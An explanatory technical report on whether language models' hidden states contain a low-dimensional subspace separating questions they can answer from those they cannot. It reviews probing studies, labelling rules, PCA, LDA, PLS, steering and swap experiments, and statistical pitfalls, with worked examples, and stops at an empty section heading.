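# Low-dimensional subspaces that separate known from unknown questions in language models

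## What it means for a model to know the answer to a question

A large language model is a neural network that reads text, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and writes by choosing one token after another. It can do this without having the fact that a question asks for. A model asked for the birth year of an obscure person will often give one as fluently as it would for a famous person. Researchers call a confident false answer a hallucination. Several studies report a pattern in the model's internal activity, present before it answers, that differs between the questions it will get right and the questions it will get wrong. This finding often comes with a stronger claim, that the pattern occupies only a few of the thousands of dimensions in which the activity varies.

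Testing either claim requires first deciding what it means for a model to "know" an answer. Researchers have defined this in quite different ways, and the choice of definition can change whether a large share of the questions count as known or unknown.

### Hidden states and where to read them

The network is a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. As it reads a question, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token after each layer. This vector is the hidden state, and its length, the width of the model, is typically a few thousand. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, write the rule as

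$$h_n^{(l)} = f_\theta\left(h_1^{(l-1)}, \ldots, h_n^{(l-1)}\right)$$

where $n$ is the position of the token, $l$ is the layer and $\theta$ stands for the weights that the model learned in training. So the hidden state of a token depends on that token and the ones before it, as they stood one layer down, and on nothing that comes later. A question of $N$ tokens in a model of $L$ layers yields $N \times L$ hidden states.

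This is why most studies look at the last token of the question. In "When was the player Wilson Brown born?", the hidden states at "player" would be the same whatever name followed. Only the last token can draw on the whole question, and the model has not yet begun its answer at that point. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) choose this position in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* because what they find there reflects the question and whether the model knows the answer, rather than whether a particular answer is correct.

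Using the last token's hidden state is a convention, and that position may not be the best. Chen and colleagues asked Llama-8B whether it was capable of answering each of a set of mathematics problems, then computed the probability of "Yes" from the hidden states at every layer for the last several token positions. The state that best separated the problems the model could solve from those it could not was at layer 27, not at the last token of the last layer.

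### Probes and AUROC

People can't interpret the few thousand numbers in a hidden state by looking at them, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the hidden state while the model itself stays fixed. Most probes are linear, meaning that they multiply each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, add up the results and add a constant to get a score $w^\top h + b$. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score depends only on how far along that direction a state lies.

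Researchers find the direction in different ways. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, average the hidden states for questions the model answered correctly and subtract the average for questions it got wrong. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, fit a logistic regression, which separates the two groups with a flat boundary (a hyperplane), and treat a state's distance from the boundary as a measure of confidence. Both papers use a simple method rather than the most powerful classifier available. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues say they did so to test whether a single direction is enough to separate the two groups, since a flexible classifier could succeed on information that the model holds only in a nonlinear form.

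The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For example, if a probe gives three known questions the scores 3, 2 and 0, and two unknown questions the scores 1 and −1, the known question scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is about 0.83. AUROC needs no cut-off, so it is convenient for comparing probes, but it doesn't measure whether the scores are meaningful as probabilities.

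A high AUROC doesn't show how a probe separates known from unknown questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) distinguishes comparisons across questions, where a probe can succeed just by recognizing hard questions, from comparisons between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, where recognizing difficulty doesn't help. A probe that reads only the question has one hidden state per question, so it can't be tested with the second kind of comparison. Question difficulty is therefore a rival explanation for every result from such a probe until someone rules it out.

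### The first attempt: training a model to predict its own success

The research grew out of *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. For each question, they drew 30 answers from the model and graded them. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training set. They then added a small output unit to the network, read its score at the last token of the question, and trained the unit and the whole model together.

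On held-out questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864. With the same trivia-only training, it scored 0.928 on simple arithmetic but only 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and 0.606 on LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage. P(IK) also changed with the material in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%, but it rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. So P(IK) is closer to a measure of whether the model can answer given the prompt than of whether it has stored the fact.

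Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) measures more than a question's difficulty, using two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different training text. They compared scores on the test questions that only one model answered correctly, 650 for A and 826 for B. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. If P(IK) measured difficulty alone, both models should have had the higher average on the same set. Instead, each had the higher average on its own set, but the gap was around six percentage points, which suggests that a good part of the score depends on the question and only some of it on the model.

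The training changed the whole network, so the experiment could not show that the original model already contained the signal in a simple form. Later researchers left the model unchanged and trained only a probe on its hidden states. An and colleagues cite question-only probes of this kind from 2023 and 2024, and most of the evidence on low-dimensional subspaces comes from this line of work.

### Deciding which questions count as known

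The test that takes the least compute is to grade a single answer. The model answers by greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at every step, and the question counts as known if the answer is right. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and An and colleagues all label their questions this way. Chen and colleagues call it a heuristic, because another way of choosing tokens might have produced a better answer.

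Other studies sample many answers to each question and count how many are correct. Kadavath and colleagues require more than half to be correct, though for GSM8K they sometimes lowered the threshold to a quarter because so few problems met the higher one. Yang and colleagues sample ten answers and call a question known if at least seven are right, unknown if at least seven are wrong, and drop the rest. An and colleagues describe a stricter rule that keeps a question only if all ten answers are right or all ten are wrong.

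Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, replaced the single cutoff between known and unknown with four grades. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers for each set. A question is HighlyKnown if every greedy answer is right (24% of questions), MaybeKnown if some but not all are (23%), WeaklyKnown if no greedy answer is right but at least one sampled answer is (17%), and Unknown if no answer is right (36%). "Known" therefore covers 24% of the questions if it requires the top grade, and 64% if any correct answer counts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses the same grades with 20 prompt variations.

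Another approach doesn't require the model to produce the answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) score a set of right answers and a set of plausible wrong ones with some method that uses the model. They define the degree of knowledge as the fraction of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher, so knowledge is perfect when this is true of every pair. The result depends on the scoring method. If the scores come from a probe on the hidden states, a model can count as knowing facts that it hardly ever states.

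The table uses an invented question, "Which river runs through the town of Ellmoor?", whose right answer is the Aske. It shows how the label changes with the number of right answers in ten samples. For the ranking rule, an answer's score is how often the model gives it. In the last column, the seven wrong answers are spread over four other rivers, none named more than twice.

| Rule | 7 of 10 right | 6 of 10 right | 3 of 10 right |
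|---|---|---|---|
| More than half right (Kadavath and colleagues) | known | known | unknown |
| At least 7 right, or at least 7 wrong (Yang and colleagues) | known | dropped | unknown |
| All right or all wrong (the strict rule in An and colleagues) | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Any answer right (Gekhman and colleagues, 2024) | known | known | known |
| Right answer outranks every wrong one (Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) | known | known | known |

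Greedy decoding would probably return the Aske in all three cases, but it might not, because choosing the most probable token at each step can miss the most probable whole answer. The sampled results also vary by chance. If the model's true rate of right answers on this question were exactly 70%, a new set of ten samples would contain seven or more right answers only about 65% of the time, and Yang and colleagues' rule would drop the question in most of the other runs.

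*KA2L* (2026) reports a real borderline case much like this one, with ten answers to the question of where the ice-cream brand Häagen-Dazs originated. Two answers were the United States, which is correct, four were Poland, two were Scandinavia, one was Belgium and one was Jamaica. The question is unknown under the seven-of-ten rule because eight answers are wrong, but known under the any-answer rule.

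Whether a question is labeled known or unknown also depends on its wording. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) rephrases each question without adding information and finds that the model answers some questions correctly in one wording but not in another. The labels stabilize at about ten paraphrases, but the label "never right" remains provisional because the model could still answer another paraphrase correctly.

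A model can also answer correctly by luck. Kadavath and colleagues give an example, which they credit to Owain Evans, in which a model is asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four. An and colleagues count lucky guesses among the reasons that known and unknown questions overlap near their probe's boundary, in a region they call a gray zone. A study that drops the questions in the middle removes many of the cases that are hardest for a probe to classify, so its AUROC should be higher than that of a study that keeps them, even if the two models register what they know equally well.

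### Four contrasts that are easy to confuse

Even with the labelling rule fixed, studies differ in what they compare. In this report, known questions are those that a given model answers correctly, and unknown questions are those that it does not. The label therefore depends on the model as well as the question. For example, a large model might know the answer to "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?", a question from the data of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, while a small model might not.

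Entity familiarity is whether the model has encountered the person, place or work that the question names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compare questions such as "When was the player LeBron James born?" with the same question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. They count an entity as known if the model gets at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it gets them all wrong. They read the hidden state at the last token of the name, before the model has seen what the question asks. A model can be familiar with LeBron James without knowing who taught him mathematics at school. It can also guess a town's country from the sound of the name without having encountered the town. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that guesses may have put some entities in the wrong group, and they caution that awareness of entities need not imply any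 other form of self-knowledge.

An unanswerable question is one that no model could answer from what is given. "In what year did Napoleon land on the Moon?" has a false premise; other unanswerable questions leave out essential information or ask about something nobody has found out. "What is the capital of Toledo District?" is answerable (Punta Gorda, in Belize), but PaLM 2-S got it right only some of the time. A probe that separates answerable from unanswerable questions may be responding to a conflict between parts of the question, which an ordinary question about an obscure fact doesn't have.

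The contrast between true and false answers can be measured only when the text already contains an answer. Researchers give the model "What is the capital of Australia?" followed by "Canberra" or "Vienna", and read the hidden state after the answer. A hidden state is called teacher-forced when the researchers supply the answer instead of letting the model write it. A model could reject Vienna because it associates Vienna with Austria, without being able to produce "Canberra" itself. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues make the general point that knowing an answer is wrong does not guarantee knowing the right one.

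These contrasts overlap, since models tend to know more about entities that appear often in their training data. A direction found with one contrast may well carry some information about another, but this has to be measured each time. Transfer can fail even within a single contrast. The direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found with trivia questions carried over to questions about cities and birth years, but it barely helped predict which GSM8K problems the same models would solve.

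### The low-dimensional claim

A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions in the space of hidden states, and its dimension is the number of those directions that are independent. The claim that a model's knowledge of what it can answer lies in a small subspace has at least three readings:

- **Class spread:** the hidden states of one class, known or unknown, vary along only a few directions, which makes the class compact.
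- **Separating subspace:** a few directions are enough to tell known questions from unknown ones, however widely each class spreads.
- **Causal subspace:** altering the hidden states along a few directions changes what the model does, for instance whether it answers or declines, or changes the prediction under study.

Evidence for one reading may not support the others. A linear probe can separate known from unknown questions well even if the activations for each class fill thousands of dimensions, as long as the two classes sit slightly apart along a single line. The direction the probe finds may also reflect only how rare a name is, which correlates with not knowing the answer, while other directions determine whether the model answers or declines.

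## How a subspace is estimated from activations

The three readings of the low-dimensional claim need different calculations, but all start from the same data, a table with one row per question and one column per dimension of the hidden state. The causal reading also needs an experiment in which researchers alter the hidden states and run the rest of the model.

### From questions to a table of hidden states

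The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Label each question as known or unknown by a fixed rule.
2. Divide the questions into training, validation and test sets, with the two labels in equal numbers where possible.
3. Run the model on every question and record the hidden state at one layer and one token position.
4. Centre the hidden states by subtracting the average over the training set.
5. Estimate a direction or subspace from the training set, settle any remaining choices (such as the layer) on the validation set, and compute the AUROC on the test set.

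Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, follow this outline to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, where the model gets a passage that may not contain the answer. They took 4,000 examples from each of four datasets and used 1,200 for training, 800 for validation and 2,000 for testing, with half of each set unanswerable. They recorded hidden states at the fixed formatting tokens after the question.

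Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied a distinction closer to that between known and unknown questions. They gave each model 4,000 questions from PopQA, a dataset about famous and obscure entities, and collected one greedy answer and five sampled answers to each. Their probe uses the activation at the last prompt token to separate questions with at least one correct answer among the six from questions with none. They describe the label as showing whether the model can reach a correct answer under this sampling procedure, and don't claim that it shows whether the model knows the fact.

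Hidden states often share a large offset that is the same for every question. Without centring, which means subtracting an average, a method that looks for the direction in which hidden states are largest will mostly find that offset. The choice of average depends on whether the gap between known and unknown questions should be kept. Subtracting the overall average keeps the gap, while subtracting each class's own average removes it and leaves only the spread within the classes.

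### The difference of class means

The simplest estimate is a subtraction. Let $n_1$ be the number of known questions in the training set and $n_0$ the number of unknown ones. Then

$$\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0 = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{known}} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{unknown}} h_j$$

and the score of a new question is the projection of its hidden state onto this direction, $\Delta\mu^\top h / \lVert\Delta\mu\rVert$. A high score means that the state lies toward the known side.

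Lavi and colleagues computed one such direction for every layer and position, with unanswerable questions on the positive side. They added each candidate to the hidden states on the validation questions and measured how much more likely the model became to begin the word "unanswerable". They kept the direction with the largest effect on the output and then used it as a detector. To turn the score into a yes-or-no decision, they picked the cut-off that came nearest to catching every unanswerable question with no false alarms. The direction still separated the two classes on another dataset, but the best cut-off changed. Accuracy at a fixed cut-off can therefore be low on a new dataset even when AUROC shows that the direction still separates the classes.

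### Measuring the spread of one class

The difference of means says nothing about whether a class is compact. For that, researchers compute the covariance of the class, a matrix that records how much the hidden states vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together:

$$\Sigma_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\,\in\,c}(h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions $u_1, u_2, \ldots$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \ldots$ that satisfy $\Sigma_c u_i = \lambda_i u_i$. The first principal component $u_1$ is the direction along which the activations in the class vary most, $u_2$ is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to $u_1$, and so on. Each $\lambda_i$ is the variance along $u_i$, and $\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$ is its share of the total. Running PCA separately on the known and unknown questions gives two lists of eigenvalues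 to compare.

An effective rank condenses such a list to one number. A common version is the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

which equals $k$ when $k$ directions share the variance equally and the rest have none. Another version takes the shares $p_i = \lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$ and computes $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$. It also gives $k$ in the equal case, but the two differ otherwise. For variances of 9, 1 and 0.25, the participation ratio is 1.28 and the entropy version is 1.54, so effective ranks from two papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

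Effective rank also depends on the number of examples. Suppose hidden states are pure noise, with equal variance in all 4,096 dimensions. A sample of 2,000 would have a participation ratio of about 1,340, and a sample of 200 about 190. If a dataset contains far fewer known questions than unknown ones, the known class will look more compact for this reason alone, unless the researchers cut the larger class down to the same size.

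PCA measures flat spread. Points along a coiled wire in a room vary in three directions, although one number, the distance along the wire, is enough to locate each of them. Intrinsic dimension is meant to recover that one. The Levina–Bickel estimator uses the distances $T_1 < T_2 < \cdots < T_k$ from a point to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\hat d_k(h) = \frac{k-1}{\ln(T_k/T_1)+\ln(T_k/T_2)+\cdots+\ln(T_k/T_{k-1})}$$

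The idea is that in $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$. In a high-dimensional cloud most neighbours lie near the outer edge of the neighbourhood, so their distances are nearly equal, the logarithms are small and the estimate is large. Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an estimate of about 1, and neighbours at 1, 1.2 and 1.4 give about 4. (Real estimates use more neighbours and many points.)

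The formula gives one estimate per point, and researchers then have to combine them. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) lists the ordinary average and the harmonic mean as options. For local estimates of 4 and 12, the ordinary average is 8 and the harmonic mean is 6. The paper also uses TwoNN, an estimator based only on the ratio of a point's distances to its second and first neighbours, and GRIDE, a generalization that uses more distant neighbours because the nearest ones are sensitive to noise. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the Levina–Bickel formula to correct and incorrect cases pooled together, so it estimates the dimension of the combined set rather than of each class.

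### Compact classes and separable classes

The direction in which a class spreads most may not be the one that separates it from another class. For example, suppose hidden states have three dimensions, with known questions centred on $(0,0,1)$ and unknown questions on $(0,0,-1)$. The classes have equal numbers of questions, and both are Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction) with covariance $\mathrm{diag}(9, 1, 0.25)$.

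| Axis | Gap between class means | Variance within each class | Variance with both classes pooled | Share of pooled variance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 9 | 9 | 80% | 0.5 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9% | 0.5 |
| Third | 2 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 11% | 0.998 |

On the third axis, each class mean lies 1 unit from the overall mean, which adds 1 to the within-class variance of 0.25. The first axis holds 80% of the variance in the pooled data, so PCA selects it as the leading component, even though both classes have the same distribution along it. The third axis separates the classes almost perfectly. The difference between a random known question and a random unknown one on that axis has mean 2 and variance 0.5, so it is positive with probability $\Phi(2/\sqrt{0.5}) \approx 0.998$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

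Both classes have a participation ratio of about 1.28 because they have the same covariance. Moving the two means to the same point would not change this ratio, but it would reduce the AUROC to 0.5 in every direction. So we can't use the participation ratio here to determine whether the classes are separable. We can't use the intrinsic dimension either, because its estimate approaches 3 for both classes as the sample grows. The points in each class fill a three-dimensional region, however flattened.

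The classes can also differ in rank without this helping a linear probe. If the unknown class had a variance of 9 along the second axis, its participation ratio would rise to about 2.05, but the AUROC along that axis would still be 0.5. Showing that known questions are more compact than unknown ones therefore does not show that a direction separates them, or vice versa.

### Why one direction can be optimal

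In the example, the difference of means already points along the third axis. In real data it may also point along directions in which both classes vary a lot, and those directions add noise to the score. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for this. Its direction is

$$w_{\text{LDA}} = \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the average of the two class covariances, weighted by class size. Of all directions $w$, this one gives the largest ratio of the squared gap between the class means, $(w^\top\Delta\mu)^2$, to the variance within the classes, $w^\top\Sigma_W w$.

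If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance $\Sigma$, no classifier of any kind can do better. The best possible score for a hidden state is the ratio of its probability under one class to its probability under the other. The logarithm of each Gaussian density contains the same quadratic term, $-\tfrac12 h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

$$\log\frac{p(h\mid\text{known})}{p(h\mid\text{unknown})} = \Delta\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}h - \tfrac12(\mu_1+\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

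The first term is the LDA score and the second is a constant. *Classic machine learning methods* (2023) gives the same derivation for any number of classes. The LDA score contains all the information the hidden state has about its class, even if the state has thousands of dimensions. Its AUROC is $\Phi(D/\sqrt2)$, where $D^2 = \Delta\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$. When the covariances differ, the quadratic terms no longer cancel, and more than one direction may carry information.

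LDA corrects for differences in variance between axes. If the means in the example were $(1,0,1)$ and $(-1,0,-1)$, with the same covariance, the difference of means would point halfway between the first and third axes. Its AUROC would be only 0.82 because the large variance along the first axis dominates the score. LDA divides each component of the gap by the variance along its axis. This gives $(2/9,\ 0,\ 8)$, which points almost exactly along the third axis and has an AUROC of 0.998.

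Estimating $\Sigma_W$ is the difficulty in practice. In a model with a width of 4,096 it has more than eight million distinct entries, and with fewer examples than dimensions it has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker deal with this by adding a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

A very large $\lambda$ gives the difference of means, and a small one gives LDA if $\Sigma_W$ has an inverse. The value of $\lambda$ was set relative to the average variance per dimension, because that average was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which studies true versus false statements, uses both the difference of means, which it calls a mass-mean probe, and a version corrected for covariance, which coincides with LDA.

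### Why partial least squares may use several components

LDA yields one direction when there are two classes, so it can't be used to count dimensions. Many attempts to count them use partial least squares (PLS), a regression method that chemists developed for measurements with many correlated columns and few rows. Fordellone, Bellincontro and Mencarelli (2018), in *Partial least squares discriminant analysis*, use it to distinguish three varieties of olives from 162 trees, each with 601 spectral readings.

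PLS writes the centred table of hidden states $X$ and the centred labels $y$ in terms of the same few scores $T$:

$$X = TP^\top + E, \qquad y = TQ^\top + F$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are coefficients and $E$ and $F$ are what remains unexplained. It chooses the first direction to have the greatest covariance with the label. With labels of 1 and 0 this direction is $X^\top y = \frac{n_1 n_0}{n_1+n_0}\Delta\mu$, which is the difference of means again. As *PLS* (2014) explains, the prediction after $k$ components is the least-squares fit among all combinations of

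$$X^\top y,\quad (X^\top X)X^\top y,\quad \ldots,\quad (X^\top X)^{k-1}X^\top y$$

Each new term multiplies the previous one by $X^\top X$, which is proportional to the pooled covariance. So the later components include information about variance that the first one lacks.

In the modified example, the first PLS component is the direction $(1,0,1)$, which has an AUROC of 0.82. Multiplying it by the pooled covariance gives $(11, 0, 2.25)$. These two vectors span the plane of the first and third axes, which contains the LDA direction, so two components reach 0.998. PLS needs two components even though the best classifier uses one direction. Fordellone and colleagues note that PLS sometimes matches classification by the nearest class mean and sometimes matches LDA. This fits the account here, since PLS starts roughly at the first method and moves toward the second as components are added.

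In a dimension sweep, researchers increase the number of components and look for the best AUROC. Cho and colleagues found peaks between 2 and 8 components when separating right from wrong supplied answers. Such a peak measures how many components PLS needed with a given amount of data, but the classes don't necessarily differ along that many separate directions.

The fall after the peak is also ambiguous. *Optimal spectral shrinkage via Krylov approximation* (2026) points out that PLS estimates do not converge to the true values when the number of dimensions stays large relative to the number of examples, and that their error can fall and then rise as components are added. When data are scarce, PLS therefore tends to produce a curve that rises and falls, whether or not the underlying signal has few dimensions.

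### Comparing two subspaces

Once two subspaces have been estimated, perhaps from different datasets, the natural question is how far they overlap. Let the columns of $U$ and $V$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace. The principal angles $\theta_i$ between them come from the singular values $\sigma_i$ of a small matrix:

$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i(U^\top V)$$

The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. For example, the xy-plane and the xz-plane have principal angles of 0° and 90°, because they share the x direction and their remaining directions, y and z, are perpendicular.

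In high dimensions almost any two small subspaces are nearly perpendicular, so even a large angle between two subspaces can indicate a relation if it is smaller than the angle between random ones. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option that the model would choose. In the middle layers, the average angle between the subspaces spanned by the two probes' weights was 60° to 80°, well below the average of about 88.7° for random subspaces of the same size.

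### What steering, erasure and swapping can each show

A direction that separates two classes may not influence the model's answers. Researchers test whether it does by changing the hidden state $h$ during a run.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction $w$ to an activation $h$, giving $h' = h + \alpha w$. If adding the "unknown" direction makes the model decline more often, and adding a random direction of comparable strength doesn't, then something along $w$ affects the decision to decline. The experiment tests only one direction, so it doesn't show how many others would have worked. Steering can also make the model decline more often by damaging it in general. Sadeghi and Becker control for this by measuring how much each direction changes the model's predictions on neutral sentences, then comparing directions at equal levels of change.

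The direction that separates best may not be the best one for steering. In the modified example, the full difference of means, $(2,0,2)$, moves a typical unknown state to a typical known state. Adding only the LDA direction would shift the third coordinate and leave the first almost unchanged, which produces an unusual state. Sadeghi and Becker found this pattern for truthfulness and sentiment, where directions closer to the difference of means worked better for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For their "unknown" label, the two directions were less clearly separated.

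Erasure removes the part of an activation $h$ that lies in the subspace, leaving $h' = (I - PP^\top)h$, where the columns of $P$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. If a behaviour disappears after erasure, it depended on something in that subspace. Retraining a probe on the altered activations is a weaker test because it only shows whether the probe depended on the subspace.

Erasure can't be used to measure how many dimensions a subspace has, because removing one direction is enough to stop a linear probe from recovering a two-class label. The two class means differ only along the line $\Delta\mu$, even if they differ in thousands of coordinates, so removing that line makes them coincide. Cho and colleagues conclude the same about their own erasure experiment, which couldn't have distinguished a one-dimensional mechanism from an eight-dimensional one.

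Some methods instead remove a trained probe's direction, train a new probe and repeat. The number of rounds can exceed the number of directions that need to be removed. In the modified example, removing the LDA direction leaves an AUROC of about 0.68 because the means still differ along the first axis, so the method needs a second round. Removing $\Delta\mu$ would lower the AUROC to 0.5 in one round.

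Distributed alignment search (DAS) swaps part of a hidden state between two examples. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced it. The model runs on a base question and on a source question, and the researchers replace the base state $h_b$ by

$$h_b' = h_b + PP^\top(h_s - h_b)$$

where $h_s$ is the state from the source question and $P$ has $k$ columns. The swapped state agrees with the source inside a $k$-dimensional subspace and with the base everywhere else. DAS learns $P$ by gradient descent so that the output after the swap matches what the source would call for. For example, the base might be the question about Wilson Brown's date of birth, which the model declines, and the source the same question about LeBron James. If a three-dimensional swap reliably made the model attempt an answer about Brown, then three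 dimensions at that layer and position would be enough to control the decision.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) says that DAS assumes some invertible transformation splits the hidden state into separate parts, one for each variable of interest and one for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. Ordinary DAS uses a fixed subspace dimension $k$, so researchers have to search for the right size by hand, as *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) notes. This search gives an upper bound, because success at $k$ dimensions shows that no more than $k$ are needed for the effect under study. Steering and erasure don't give this bound, because steering never varies the number of dimensions and erasure succeeds with one regardless.

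The usefulness of the bound depends on which output the swap changes. Cho and colleagues swapped parts of stored hidden states and tested whether a classifier's prediction flipped, without running the rest of the model. If such a classifier is linear, swapping along its weight vector exchanges the two scores completely, so one dimension is always enough. The number of dimensions found this way describes how the classifier uses the hidden states, which may differ from how the model uses them.

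Swapping activations in the running model can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a direction that combines a part that varies with the property of interest but doesn't affect the output with a second part that can affect the output but normally varies little. Swapping along this direction uses variation in the first part to change the second, which changes the answer by a route the model doesn't ordinarily use. The paper recommends removing the first part and repeating the swap. If the effect stays about the same, it is less likely to have come from this unusual route.

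Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found a more general problem. Copying only a learned part of the state often changes the output more than copying the whole state does. The effects of perpendicular parts add up approximately to the effect of the whole, so if the whole state moves the output by 2 units and the learned part moves it by 5, the rest must push it back by about 3. On a sentiment task in one small model, a DAS direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as the whole state did. Most of the excess went away when they replaced the training objective, which rewarded ever larger effects, with one aimed at matching the effect of the whole state. They therefore recommend comparing every learned swap with copying the whole state.

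A successful swap also doesn't show what the subspace represents. One of the original DAS experiments tested whether one word entails another, and the subspace that seemed to encode entailment turned out to be made up of parts that encoded the identities of the words. A subspace that appears to encode whether the model knows an answer could likewise encode facts about the particular names in the dataset.

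### Statistical traps

The first risk is overfitting when there are fewer examples than dimensions. With 1,000 questions and 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always fit any assignment of labels perfectly, including a random one. Even the difference of means, which has no tunable parameters, can fit noise. If 500 examples per class are drawn from pure noise with equal variance in all 4,096 dimensions, the difference of the two sample means separates those same examples with an AUROC of about 0.998, as good as the third axis in the worked example, but scores 0.5 on new ones. If the variances are unequal, the participation ratio replaces 4,096 in this calculation, so the problem is milder when a few directions hold most of the variance.

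Unregularized LDA can still perform poorly when there are slightly more examples than dimensions. *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (2017) shows that estimating the covariance multiplies the effective distance between the classes by $\sqrt{1-y}$, where $y$ is the ratio of dimensions to examples. With 4,096 dimensions and about 5,500 examples, the factor is one half, which would reduce an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.74 on new questions. A poor result from unregularized LDA is therefore weak evidence that separating the classes requires more than one direction.

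A few dimensions with very large activations cause a different failure. Suppose the worked example had a fourth axis with a variance of 10,000 and no true gap between the classes. With 100 questions per class, chance would typically produce a gap of about 14 along that axis, seven times the real gap on the third, and the estimated direction would point almost entirely along the fourth axis. Cho and colleagues met this problem in GPT-2, a small older model. When they used the difference of means in the raw hidden states to separate right from wrong supplied answers, it had an AUROC of 0.469, slightly worse than guessing. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance raised the AUROC to 0.719. But in the original worked example, rescaling would also raise each class's participation ratio from 1.28 to about 2.4, so a claim about compactness has to state whether the researchers rescaled.

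Picking the best layer on the test data inflates the result. If no layer carries any signal and the test set has 100 questions of each class, one layer's AUROC will vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best of 32 independent layers would then be expected to reach about 0.58. Real layers resemble their neighbours, so the inflation would be smaller. Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by choosing a layer in advance, at about 44% of the model's depth. A later sweep across layers showed that the best layer's AUROC was at most 0.004 higher.

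Another remedy is nested cross-validation, which repeats the choice inside each training portion and measures performance on questions that played no part in the choice. Cho and colleagues used it as a check and got AUROCs within 0.03 of their ordinary ones for two models. But they compared it with runs that fixed the number of PLS components at eight, so the check doesn't show how much choosing the best layer adds to the AUROC. They also kept every version of a question in the same portion of the data. Any such study needs to do this, because a probe could otherwise score well on a question by having trained on another version of it.

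Finally, the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and number of dimensions, needs to be repeated with shuffled labels to show what AUROC it can reach by chance. A separate comparison with random subspaces of the same dimension tests whether the chosen directions matter. If eight random directions separate known from unknown questions nearly as well as the eight that PLS selected, the signal is spread widely through the hidden states, and a good AUROC in the PLS subspace is not evidence that the signal is confined to it.

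## Evidence from the shape of the activations without a trained classifier

Researchers can test whether the known or the unknown questions form a compact class without training a probe. The most direct test would be to run PCA separately on questions that a model answers correctly and on an equal number that it gets wrong, then compare the eigenvalues. None of the five studies described below did this. They measured related properties of the activations, some of which have little to do with dimension.

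### One known subject against many unknown ones

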